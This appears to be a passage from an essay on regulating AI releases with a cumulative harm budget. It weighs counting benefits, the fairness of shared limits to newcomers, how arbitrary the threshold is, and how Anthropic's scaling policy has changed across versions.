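Benefits accumulate as well as harms, but a budget counts only the harms. Suppose release 8 is the model that explains prescriptions in forty more languages. It causes 100 poisonings a year and prevents 300, so a regulator who blocks it because the budget has run out causes 200 more poisonings a year. This is a good objection to a rigid budget, but it is weaker if the developer can stay within the budget by withdrawing something else, such as the celebrity voices it added at release 3. The budget then forces the developer to choose between a valuable feature and a frivolous one, which it never had to do when each release was approved separately.

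A regulator could also let companies count benefits directly, much as Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether benefits justify the risks. Companies would need to measure benefits and harms from the same baseline. If a company measured benefits from the starting model and harms from the previous release, it would count all the accumulated benefits but only the latest added harm, and almost any release would seem worthwhile.

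Newcomers can object that a shared limit favors established companies. If one company has used 1.4 of the 1.5 points available to the whole market, the next has only 0.1 left, even if its model is more useful. The established company would therefore have good reason to support the rule. Equal shares would help, but they would have to shrink whenever another company arrived. Shares that expire after a few years seem better, because the older company would then have to repair or retire its models to keep its place. Anthropic recommends sparing small developers unnecessary paperwork, which is reasonable for reporting. Exempting them from the limit itself would be risky, since twenty small companies can do as much harm together as one large one.

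The choice of 1.5 points is arbitrary. A budget of 1.3 would have stopped the series at release 7 and a budget of 1.7 at release 9, and nobody could show that either was wrong. Most useful limits are arbitrary in this way, and the case for Schelling fences applies here too. The greater danger is that people will move the limit when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do this whenever a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, and he would rather they kept to the threshold even then and accepted some loss.

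Release limits can change gradually, just as models do. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one that let the company's trust demand an outside review. Others loosened it. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 dropped hacking as a category, and Mowshowitz thinks a later edit narrowed the threshold for new biological weapons. Anthropic promises in the policy to provide a changelog of how each new version differs from the one before, but a reader who wants to know how far the policy has moved since 2023 has to compare the latest version with the first.
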